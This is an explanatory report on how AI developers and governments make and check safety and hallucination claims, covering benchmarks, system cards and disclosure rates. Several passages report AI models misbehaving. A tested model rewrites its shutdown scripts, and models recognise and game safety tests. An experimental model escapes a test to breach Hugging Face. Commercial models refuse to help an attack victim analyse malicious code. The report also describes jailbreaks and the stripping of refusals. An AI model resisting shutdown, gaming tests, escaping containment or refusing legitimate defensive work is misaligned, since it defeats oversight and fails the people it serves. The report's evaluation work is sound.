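# Safety and reliability claims in international AI competition

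## Who makes safety and reliability claims about AI, and to whom

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies, and the governments of the countries they work in, compete on safety and reliability as well as capability. A safety claim is a public statement that an AI system, its developer or its country's AI is safe, secure or under control. A reliability claim is about how consistently a system gives correct results. Both appear in product announcements, test reports and summit statements. By late 2026 they had become a regular part of the rivalry between the United States and China.

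In October the US Department of Homeland Security told federal civilian agencies to remove products made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and other firms' products built with them, according to Associated Press' *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026). Chan's *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban* (2026) reported that US officials argued the company's models "present multiple threat vectors", including servers in China and the possibility that China would obtain sensitive data. The next month, an independent safety assessment that DeepSeek had commissioned, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), found that the company's newest model was substantially safer than its predecessor and that its dangerous capabilities were below those of the strongest competing models.

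### Four kinds of claim

Some safety claims are about measured behaviour. When Tencent (2026) announced its Hy4 model on November 4, it reported a hallucination rate of 7.2% in its internal evaluations, down from 12.95% for a preview version. Hallucinations are false statements that a model presents as fact. Anyone with the model and the test questions could repeat the measurement, but people without the questions have to rely on Tencent's report.

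Other claims are about process, such as a developer's statement that it ran tests or followed a procedure. DeepSeek's commissioning of tests from Concordia AI is an example, and the evidence for it is in the terms of the contract. Concordia AI stated that it designed and ran the tests itself, that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and that the fee did not depend on them. Good terms make the findings more believable, but a developer can commission excellent tests of a dangerous model.

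A claim of restraint is a statement that a company delayed or limited a model. Liu (2026) reported in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January for safety reasons. Restraint is hard to verify because the evidence is something that did not happen. Outsiders can see a delay, but a shortage of computing power or ordinary project problems could also cause one.

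The broadest claims are about countries. After US president Donald Trump met his Chinese counterpart, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen in November, China said in its official summary of the talks that AI should be "always under human control", a line Thorbecke (2026) quoted with some scepticism in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Some claims about countries are accusations, such as the House Homeland Security Committee's (2026) warning, in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, that the developers behind American companies' AI increasingly "answer to Beijing". Testing one model could not settle either claim, because each covers many developers and depends partly on what a government might do later.

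A single product launch can include several kinds of claims. Besides the hallucination figure, Tencent published an 81-page system card (a developer's report on a model's capabilities, tests and risks) with outside evaluations, according to Thorbecke. Chang (2026) reported in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* that the company also limited the cybersecurity data in Hy4's training to make the model less useful to attackers. A bank can't use the hallucination figure to judge the risk of misuse.

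### The competitors

The leading US laboratories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, mostly sell closed models. Customers use these through an app, a website or a programming interface, while the company keeps control of the trained parameters, or weights. The main Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot AI and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), have mostly released open-weight models, which anyone can download, run on their own computers and modify. Both countries have exceptions. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) reports that many Chinese laboratories began by building on Llama, an open-weight model from the US company Meta, and Alibaba has kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship closed.

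The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that Chinese models are 3 to 12 months behind the best American ones in a report that appeared in Chinese as Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee argued that the gap in cybersecurity is now less than six months. The think tank also found that Chinese models were priced at as little as one seventeenth of comparable US models. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, by Hall, cites a Mozilla count in which seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight.

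American and Chinese developers therefore use safety claims differently. American laboratories that charge more can cite safety as a reason to pay the higher price. Chinese developers already offer lower prices, but need to answer the objection that their models are untrustworthy. US agencies have added to that objection. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese developers of breaching American companies' terms by training their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation.

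European firms and others also sell trust based on control. The French developer Mistral AI, for instance, lets customers run its models on their own servers, out of a foreign supplier's reach. The industry calls this "AI sovereignty", and by July 2026 the market was large enough that Stanford HAI published a survey of it and advised governments to manage their dependence on others rather than try to end it. Sovereignty benefits a ministry worried about being cut off, but it has little to do with reliability, because the same model hallucinates just as often wherever it runs.

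### Two layers of safeguards

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, and they come in two layers. Developers build the inner layer into the model by training it to refuse. The service that runs the model adds the outer layer, such as filters on requests and answers or checks on suspicious accounts. Customers of a closed model normally get both layers, while someone who downloads an open-weight model gets only the inner one.

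DeepSeek acknowledged this difference in a risk policy published on December 3, 2026. Liu reported that the company now assesses open-weight release separately from its own online service, and leaves out the outer layer when testing any model it intends to release openly. Concordia AI's results show how much can depend on that layer. DeepSeek's model rewrote the scripts meant to shut it down in 40% of the relevant cases without added safeguards and in 12% with them. Concordia AI advised caution about this result because the model often showed signs of recognising this kind of exercise as a test. The added safeguards also improved the model's scores by 18.2 to 47.3 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk, in tests against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer what it would normally refuse.

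Users can also remove the inner layer from an open-weight model by retraining it until it stops refusing. The House Homeland Security Committee estimated that doing this to Z.AI's newest model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. A developer that discovers the problem later cannot recall the copies, while the developer of a closed model can tighten its safeguards overnight or cut off a customer.

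That control can also hinder legitimate users, as an incident in summer 2026 showed. An experimental OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Hall, the platform's staff first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but these refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the staff used a Chinese open-weight model. Such refusals support a claim of safety, but here they left the victim of an attack unable to rely on the American models.

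Safety also depends on factors outside both layers. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that it increasingly depends on "the whole system around a model", including the permissions an AI agent receives and whether it works in an isolated environment. A model poses different risks when it can access a company's files than when it can only answer questions. So a claim that a model is safe is incomplete without information about who is running it, which safeguards they use and what the model can access.

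### The audiences and what they can check

Customers are best able to check claims about everyday reliability. A company can try a model on its own work and count the errors. The House Homeland Security Committee reviewed internal evaluation records of this sort in an inquiry that covered Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Customers cannot inspect the training data, and sometimes they do not know whose model they have, because a supplier can download an open-weight model, adapt it, rename it and sell it inside another product without disclosing its origin.

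Regulators can demand documents that customers never see, but the developer usually wrote those documents or chose and paid the people who did. In 2026, the European Union's AI Office began to address this problem by inviting 20 organisations, including Concordia AI, to a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be.

Allied governments can pool their expertise. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. One test measured whether the model could turn a given software vulnerability into a complete working attack. Checking how an app handles data needs no laboratory, since officials can read its privacy policy and find out where its servers are. By early 2025, Italy, Taiwan, Australia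 and South Korea had all barred DeepSeek's app from government devices over its handling of data, according to CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*.

How thoroughly a rival government can test a model depends heavily on whether its weights are public. American officials can download most Chinese models and test them for as long as they like. Chinese officials can examine American models less fully, because the weights are secret and the developers restrict access by geography. Developers who release their weights therefore expose themselves to the most hostile testing, and a rival that finds faults has a strong incentive to publicise them.

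The public can check few claims about AI safety and reliability. People may notice when a chatbot gets a fact wrong, but many use AI without knowing it, for example when a pharmacy texts them about a prescription. Otherwise they depend on journalists and on what developers choose to publish. In China, the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 3.6% of 857 releases, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

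### Why buyers cannot see what they are paying for

A buyer knows a model's price in advance and learns within a week or two whether it is fast and useful. Safety is harder to judge, partly because dangerous mistakes can be too rare to show up in a trial. If a model makes one such mistake in every 10,000 tasks, a buyer who tries it on 100 tasks has a 99% chance of seeing none. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the buyer would need to run about 30,000 tasks and be able to recognise the mistake.

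Attackers make the problem worse because they search for failures that ordinary use would never produce. Concordia AI found that DeepSeek's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model's responses. A customer who tried the model without attacking it would not see this drop.

A buyer also cannot tell from a year without an incident whether a model is safe, because it may only mean that nobody has attacked the model yet. Economists call a quality like this a credence quality, meaning one that buyers cannot judge even after purchase and have to take on trust, as when a mechanic says the brakes needed replacing. The harm may also fall on people who did not buy the model. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker used a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model to breach several large South Korean banks and other financial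 institutions, according to public reports that the House Homeland Security Committee cited.

When buyers cannot tell which of two models is safer, they have no reason to pay more for the safer one, so its developer earns nothing extra for its additional spending on safety. A competitor can make the same safety claim simply by issuing a press release. This is consistent with the committee's account of why American companies choose Chinese models, which named cost, customisation and near-frontier performance, all of which a buyer can observe in a trial.

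This is also why a believable claim is worth money. It can win a contract when two products otherwise look alike, or get a product past a cautious legal department. Developers therefore look for costly signals, meaning acts that make a claim believable because they would be too expensive for a developer whose claim was false. Paying an evaluator that is free to publish embarrassing results, such as the 40% figure for rewritten shutdown scripts, is one such signal. It is probably a modest one, because DeepSeek still decided whom to hire and which model to submit.

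### One Chinese word for safety and security

English speakers usually distinguish safety (protection from accidents) from security (protection from enemies). The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both. In her article on DeepSeek's policy, Liu used it for the safeguards around a model (*anquan hulan*), for safety evaluations (*anquan pinggu*) and for society's defences against attack (*anquan fangyu*). The Chinese translation of the American think tank's report used it for national security (*guojia anquan*).

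*Anquan* also covers politics. China's 2023 rules for generative AI services forbid content that incites subversion of state power or endangers national security, so a developer that trains its model to avoid such content can describe this as *anquan* work. A Chinese company that advertises "safe AI" may mean that the model will not escape human control, that hackers cannot hijack it, or that it will not produce politically forbidden content. These meanings can overlap. Thorbecke argued that Beijing's preoccupation with control gives it its own reason to worry about autonomous machines.

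English speakers don't always distinguish "safety" from "security". The British government's testing body was the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security". The American case against DeepSeek also uses both senses, which explains how the claims of autumn 2026 could differ so much without contradicting each other. The Department of Homeland Security was worried about servers in China and who might read the data on them. Concordia AI tested for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and loss of control. A US official could therefore accept every number in Concordia AI's assessment and still keep the ban. A company outside government could address the concern about servers by downloading the weights and running the model on its own machines, but the model would then lack the outer layer of safeguards.

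## Competing on hallucination and factual reliability

A developer can lower its model's hallucination rate without making the model's answers more trustworthy, and two hallucination tests can rank the same models differently. To judge a hallucination rate, a buyer has to know what the test counted as a failure and how often the model declined to answer.

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) opens with questions about Adam Kalai, one of its authors. Three popular models, OpenAI's ChatGPT, DeepSeek's model and Meta's Llama, each gave a different wrong title for his doctoral dissertation. Another DeepSeek model gave three different wrong dates for his birthday, although it had been told to answer only if it knew.

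The researchers, most of whom worked at OpenAI, trace these errors to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a very large body of text. Models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so a model that has not memorised a person's birthday cannot work it out. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

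The proof compares writing a true statement with recognising one. A model assigns a probability to every statement it might produce, so anyone can turn it into a true-or-false classifier by accepting the statements above some probability and rejecting the rest. If nothing in the training text separates people's true birthdays from false ones, that classifier will make many mistakes, and a model that generates birthdays must make them too. Kalai and colleagues show that the share of errors in the generated text is at least about twice the classifier's error rate, minus corrections that are usually small. This holds even if the training text contains no errors.

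A finished product doesn't have to hallucinate. A model that always replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, and developers could use the second stage, post-training, to teach a model to reply that way when it doesn't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers compete on discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its marking guide "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

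A developer that trains its model to top these rankings therefore also trains it to give confident answers when it is uncertain. The paper's argument establishes that this incentive exists, but the paper does not include an experiment that trains the same model under two marking schemes and measures the difference. Some of the best evidence that developers can change this behaviour came later, from large differences in hallucination rates between one model and its successor.

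### When a guess pays

The remedy is to deduct something for a wrong answer. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer, zero for declining and minus *k* for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score from guessing is *p* − *k*(1 − *p*). Guessing beats declining when this is more than zero:

*p* > *k*(1 − *p*), which rearranges to *p* > *k*/(1 + *k*)

With no penalty for wrong answers, the confidence threshold for answering is zero, and even a guess with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right is worth making. A penalty of 1 raises the threshold to 50%, a penalty of 3 to 75%, and a penalty of 9 to 90%.

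Kalai and colleagues propose that a test's designer first choose a confidence threshold *t*, then set the penalty for a wrong answer at *t*/(1 − *t*) and state both in the question. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3.) Stating the penalty makes the comparison fairer. If the test doesn't state it, a bold model may do better under one penalty and a cautious model under another, and a developer with a bad score can object that the test punished errors too much or too little. The researchers also want these penalties in mainstream tests, such as those for coding, because they expect developers to neglect a separate hallucination test while the main ones still reward guessing.

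The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the user. Someone who wants ideas for a birthday party loses almost nothing from a bad suggestion. A pharmacist checking a dose might want the model to answer only if it is 99% sure, which corresponds to a penalty of 99. When a developer advertises one hallucination figure to both customers, either the developer or whoever wrote the test has chosen the penalty for them.

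### Three ways to score the same answers

The most useful test for comparing countries is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models from many developers. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. The model being tested has no web search and is told to answer only if it is confident, since declining is better than being wrong. A second AI model marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The original grader was one of Google's Gemini models, which is a little awkward because the test also ranks Google's products, but Jackson and colleagues chose it because it agreed with human markers better than the alternatives they tried.

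The test produces three figures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly instead of declining or giving a partial answer. The net score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, as a percentage of all questions, so it runs from −100 to 100. This is the same as setting *k* at 1, so a model gains from answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right.

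The hallucination rate can be misleading because its denominator, the number of questions a model doesn't answer correctly, depends on how much the model knows. For example, two hypothetical models might each be asked 100 questions. Model A answers 70 correctly and 15 incorrectly, and declines the other 15, so its hallucination rate is 50% (15 of 30). Model B answers 20 correctly and 16 incorrectly, and declines the other 64. Its rate is 20% (16 of 80), although it gives more wrong answers than Model A and fewer right ones.

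| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70 | 20 |
| False answers | 15 | 16 |
| Declined | 15 | 64 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 20% |
| Hallucination rate | 50% | 20% |
| Net score | 55 | 4 |
| Share of its answers that are false | 18% | 44% |

Model B's developer can truthfully advertise a hallucination rate less than half that of Model A, even though Model B gives one more false answer and 50 fewer right ones. The last row probably matters most to a person reading the output, since almost half of Model B's answers are false.

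The hallucination rate is still useful to some buyers because it measures how well a model recognises that it doesn't know an answer. A company can then send every question the model declines to a search engine or a member of staff. Jackson and colleagues made this case for Anthropic's small Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. Those figures also imply that it gave about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 16 right ones.

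The net score is harder to inflate, but a model that declined every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models in the original study. None came close to doing this, and the most cautious attempted 42% of the questions. Zero would have ranked this high because most models did badly in 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but its hallucination rate of 81% implies about 49 false answers per 100 questions. Claude 4.1 Opus got slightly fewer right, 36%, but came first with a net score of 4.8 because it guessed less.

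### American, Chinese and European scores

Scores have risen a great deal since then. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition of the test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score subtracts false answers, which the model gave to 12 of every 100 questions. Because it failed to answer 21 of every 100 correctly, its hallucination rate is about 57%, which would look poor in an advertisement even though the model is the most accurate on the test.

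Rates vary widely among the other leading American models. In autumn 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, both at their maximum reasoning effort, compared with 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Google's rates are low enough to be informative without accuracy figures. Even if Argon had answered no questions correctly, a 4% rate would mean about four false answers per 100 questions, a third of Fable's number.

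Google's caution probably reduces the number of questions Argon answers correctly. Argon is not among the top three on net score, so it scored at most 64, and with a hallucination rate of 4%, its accuracy is at most about 66%. For every 100 questions, Fable therefore gives at least 13 more correct answers than Argon and around 8 to 12 more false ones. A buyer would prefer Fable unless false answers do enough harm to outweigh the additional correct ones.

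The best-documented Chinese result is for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested it at its launch in July and found that accuracy had risen from 33% for the previous model, Kimi K2.6, to 46%, but that the hallucination rate had "regressed" from 39% to 51%. These figures imply that, per 100 questions, Kimi K3 gave 13 more right answers than the old model and one or two more false ones (about 28, up from about 26). This is a real case of the problem in the invented example, because the hallucination rate rose while the share of the model's answers that were false fell.

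| Model | Country | When tested | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | False answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | US | 2025 | 39% | 81% | about 49 |
| Kimi K2.6 | China | 2026, first edition | 33% | 39% | about 26 |
| Kimi K3 | China | July 2026, first edition | 46% | 51% | about 28 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | US | Autumn 2026, v1.1 | at most about 66% | 4% | fewer than 5 |
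| Claude Fable 5.2 | US | November 2026, v1.1 | 79% | about 57% | 12 |

These results don't show that either American or Chinese models generally hallucinate less. When Kimi K3 came out, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost about the same to run and had a hallucination rate of 92%. Two months later, Artificial Analysis measured GPT-5.6 Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, at 51%, the same rate as Kimi K3. Another Chinese model, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, had the third-lowest rate, 25%, in an earlier Artificial Analysis ranking. The gap between Google and its American rivals is larger than any of these differences between countries.

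In another earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, a Chinese model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. It has only about a billion parameters, far too few to store much specialist knowledge, so it probably reached 1% by declining to answer nearly every question. In the current edition, a similarly small model, LFM3-1.7B, is third at 8%, just behind Google's two models.

No European model ranks in the top three for accuracy, hallucination rate or net score, so Mistral has no first place to advertise on these measures. The rankings don't show how far behind Mistral is, because three versions of Claude Fable 5.2 take all three top places on two of the measures.

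Several features of the test limit comparisons. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company's main set of tests, which includes this one, is primarily in English. A Chinese model that knows Chinese tax law well may get little credit for it, and the results are of little help in deciding which model a hospital in Chengdu should trust. The October 2026 edition also removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than before. Kimi K3's 51% and Claude Fable's 57% therefore come from different sets of questions. In August, Artificial Analysis had already upgraded the AI models that grade answers for its main index, which raised scores slightly.

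The rate also depends on the model's settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11% at high reasoning effort but 4% at medium effort, so Google could truthfully report either number. A developer could also train specifically on the questions that Artificial Analysis has published. Artificial Analysis checked for this by comparing 86 models' scores on public and private questions, which were almost identical. That is good evidence against memorised answers, but the comparison would not detect whether a developer had trained its model to decline any question that resembled a quiz, since the private questions resemble a quiz too.

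### Tests that supply the document

Many businesses need a model to summarize text they supply, such as a contract or a set of search results, rather than to recall facts. They want to know whether the summary will stick to what is in the source, which is usually called faithfulness. In 2023 Vectara, whose products answer questions from a customer's own documents, launched a public leaderboard for faithfulness, which it has since replaced with a more detailed one.

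Faithfulness tests and recall tests can score the same sentence differently. Suppose a model summarises a report on a drug's side effects and correctly adds that regulators approved the drug in 2019, which the report never mentioned. A faithfulness test would count the addition as a hallucination, but a recall test would give the model credit for knowing it. Extensive knowledge can therefore raise a model's recall ranking but lower its faithfulness ranking if the model adds outside facts to its summaries.

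A model can reach a low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience by saying "I don't know", but that strategy is useless on the summarisation test, which supplies the text. Google's 4% may therefore reflect a skill that has little to do with summarising. AA-Omniscience also divides false answers by the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly, while the summarisation test divides unfaithful summaries by all the summaries the model wrote. The same model could have a rate of 50% on AA-Omniscience and 5% on the summarisation test.

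Kalai and colleagues give an example of how the causes of hallucination can differ. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. DeepSeek's R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly. More reasoning fixed that error because the information was in the question, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as someone's birthday.

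Another difficulty with faithfulness tests is deciding whether each summary is faithful. Vectara's original leaderboard used an AI model for this. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues reported that limitations in such detectors led them to develop a second approach. They also found that models still often add unsupported material even when given the relevant text. On one collection of hard cases, most of the leading detectors were right only about half the time. A detector's errors could easily account for a one-percentage-point difference between two models on such a leaderboard.

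### How developers advertise reductions

Developers typically advertise a percentage reduction in errors from an earlier model. In May 2025 DeepSeek announced that its updated reasoning model, R1-0528, hallucinated about 45% to 50% less than the original R1 in rewriting, summarising and reading comprehension tasks. DeepSeek ran the tests itself, and they measured faithfulness to a supplied text. In August OpenAI announced that GPT-5's responses were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. OpenAI also ran its own test, but used prompts typical of ChatGPT's users and switched web search on.

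The two 45% figures concern different tasks and baselines, and neither gives the error rate that remains. OpenAI's claim is compatible with the 81% hallucination rate that Jackson and colleagues found for GPT-5 a few months later. They removed web search and picked questions hard enough that most models failed, while ordinary ChatGPT users ask many easy questions and the model can look things up. But search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that finds nothing useful online can still either guess or say that it doesn't know.

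Google made a more detailed claim for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that on FACTS, Google's own test, the model's error rate was 55% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on questions that required web search and 35% lower on questions it had to answer from memory. Google DeepMind also reported that no model reached 70% on the test, including Gemini 3 Pro, which led with 68.8%. On another test, of short factual questions, accuracy rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

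This kind of accuracy score counts a refusal and a false answer as equally bad, so a model can improve its score and still bluff whenever it doesn't know the answer. That seems to be what happened. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* described Gemini 3 Pro as having struggled with hallucination, and reported that its successor had cut the rate by 38 percentage points. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash attracted headlines for a rate of 91%. Vice's *Google's Gemini 3 Flash Is Smart, Fast, and Weirdly Dishonest* explained that this did not make the model inaccurate. If a model with that rate answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, it would give false answers to about 36 of the other 40, which is bad but far fewer than the 91 a reader would expect from taking the headline literally.

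The hallucination rate of Google's models fell from 91% to 4%, the rate for Gemini 4 Argon, in less than a year. Greater knowledge alone can't easily explain the drop, because the rate only counts questions that the model fails to answer correctly. The drop suggests that Google changed how it trained its models to behave when they are unsure, as one would expect from the theory about incentives.

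OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as the smartest and best-aligned model in the world, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* opened with near-perfect scores in mathematics, reasoning and hacking tests. Artificial Analysis measured the hallucination rate on factual recall without tools, and found that it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with both models running at maximum effort. Accuracy also rose modestly, so the number of false answers fell by at least 44%. This is stronger evidence than OpenAI's claim for GPT-5 the year before, because an outside company used the same test that it applies to OpenAI's competitors.

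Tencent's announcement for Hy4 in November was closer to the older style. The drop in the model's hallucination rate works out at 44%, almost identical to GPT-6 Astra's, but Tencent did the measuring and the baseline was a preview of the same model. Developers release previews partly to find faults to fix before the full launch, so some improvement is expected. Hy4's final rate of 7.2% can't be compared with the rates for Kimi K3 (seven times as high) or Gemini 4 Argon (just over half as high), because those come from another test with a different denominator.

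Moonshot had a different problem with Kimi K3, since the outside measurement published on launch day included a worse hallucination rate. Accuracy and the net score had improved, and Moonshot would have had a good case for pointing to those instead. But a developer with three figures to choose from can usually find one that improved.

In *Google refuses to disclose Gemini 3.5 Flash hallucination rates, raising transparency concerns*, Werth criticised Google for withholding the model's hallucination rates and contrasted it with Anthropic and OpenAI, which publish safety measurements in their system cards. When Mashable asked about the missing data, a Google spokesperson spoke mainly about helpfulness, tone and flattery, and described work on factuality as an ongoing scientific effort. Around the same time, Google was promoting its factuality work to business customers. In August, Rashtchian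 and Morange (2026) presented Rashtchian's hallucination research on Google Cloud's website next to an invitation to try Gemini Enterprise.

Google published a table of results when it launched Gemini 4 Argon in October. The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run site, audited the table in *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026) and counted 19 rows, with Argon leading outright in 13. Google had produced Argon's scores itself in ten of the 19. Developers normally run some of their own tests, but this lets them try several settings and report the best result.

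### Do the figures win customers?

Developers have a reason to compete on reliability now that other differences have shrunk. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that in March only 22 points separated the top four companies, all American, in ratings based on users' votes, with Alibaba and DeepSeek close behind. A 22-point gap means that users prefer the higher-rated model in about 53% of comparisons. A credible claim that one model makes up fewer facts might well sway a customer who can hardly tell it from another in conversation.

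How customers choose models is harder to establish. Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026) reported in July that companies had moved from promoting their test scores to offering the best model at the lowest price. This fits the House committee's finding that American companies adopted Chinese models for their cost, flexibility and near-frontier performance. Neither source puts hallucination figures among the main reasons for choosing a model. These sources are not surveys of buyers, though, and a law firm or a hospital may choose differently from a software company that can test every answer by running the code.

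Hallucination rates can also influence buyers who never look them up. Artificial Analysis includes AA-Omniscience among the nine tests in its Intelligence Index, the single score it uses to rank models. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) attributes the model's rise partly to fewer hallucinations. Argon scored 53 on the index, level with GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous model of the same class. A developer can therefore improve its model's ranking by training it to decline more questions, even though most people read the ranking as a measure of intelligence.

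Argon's sales also would not settle whether customers are willing to pay for a model that indicates when it doesn't have an answer, because Google introduced it at half price. The discount brought the cost per task to $1.99, or 60% of GPT-6 Astra's. At the standard price, Argon would cost about a fifth more than GPT-6 Astra. If customers stay after the discount ends, that will be better evidence of their willingness to pay.

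## What developers publish about their safety tests

A buyer can compare models' hallucination rates on an independent test, but information about dangerous behaviour is harder to get. Outsiders depend mostly on developers' own documents to learn whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon or would disable the software meant to shut it down.

### What a system card contains

A system card usually reports a model's capabilities and several kinds of safety test. Developers measure how often the model refuses harmful requests, how well it resists jailbreaks, how much it could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and whether it deceives the people running it. Most cards also describe the safeguards and list known weaknesses.

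Developers can release a model while publishing much less. In August 2026 Tencent put a preview of Hy4 on Hugging Face with a model card, the page of technical notes that normally accompanies a download. The card gave the number of layers in the network, a score of 92.3 on a test of graduate-level science, and the results of a blind comparison in which 163 of Tencent's own experts slightly preferred the preview to two Chinese rivals. Tencent listed as known limitations that the model reasoned for too long about complex tasks and checked its own work too often. The card had no results on misuse or loss of control. Tencent said it "would rather ship early and hear what breaks". That is reasonable for a spreadsheet tool, but it is a risky way to find out that a model helps attackers, because nobody can recall the weights after release.

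How much of a model card outsiders can check depends largely on whether the test questions are public. Developers keep many of their questions about weapons secret because the questions could help an attacker. Developers can also leave out a test that went badly, and readers cannot tell that it is missing.

The developer of a closed model can also change the safeguards after the test. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that UK AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, meaning one method that gets past the safeguards on a range of harmful requests. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own testers had confirmed the fix, but UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration. The public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the released version was fixed.

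Outside evaluators see more than the public, but how much more varies widely. Concordia AI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro only by sending prompts through a programming interface and reading the replies. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give evaluators far more access, according to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). This includes access to the model's internal activations, its chains of thought, the version with the fewest safeguards, relevant training data and past test results. A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if it has already proved the model comparably safe, or if it cannot find an evaluator after a reasonable effort.

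Even this access would not show how a company uses its most capable models internally before it releases them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most outside evaluations have not given evaluators access to a developer's live internal systems. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, piloted the first assessment with such access. Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company complies with the law, including its requirement to publish a safety framework, but need not test the model.

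A complete and honest system card can still mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported a research lab's finding that, within a few months, Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models. For instance, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. Concordia AI also found that the August version of V4 Pro tended to search for answers directly or exploit flaws in the test environment instead of working through the problem. Concordia AI could detect this only by auditing the logs, which readers of a system card do not normally get.

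### How often Chinese developers publish results

The best count of Chinese disclosures comes from SemiAnalysis. According to China Economic Review, the firm reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and September 15, 2026 by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun. For 31 of the models, or 3.6%, SemiAnalysis found a published safety result that it could match to the specific model. Nine of those 31 had such a result at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The other 13 apparently had some safety information but no matching result.

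| What the developer had published | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A result for the model, by launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A result for the model, after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some safety information, but no matching result | 13 | 1.5% |
| Nothing about safety | 813 | 94.9% |

Safety results published after release are much less useful for open-weight models. For about one in 95 of these models, a company that downloaded the model on launch day could have read its safety results first.

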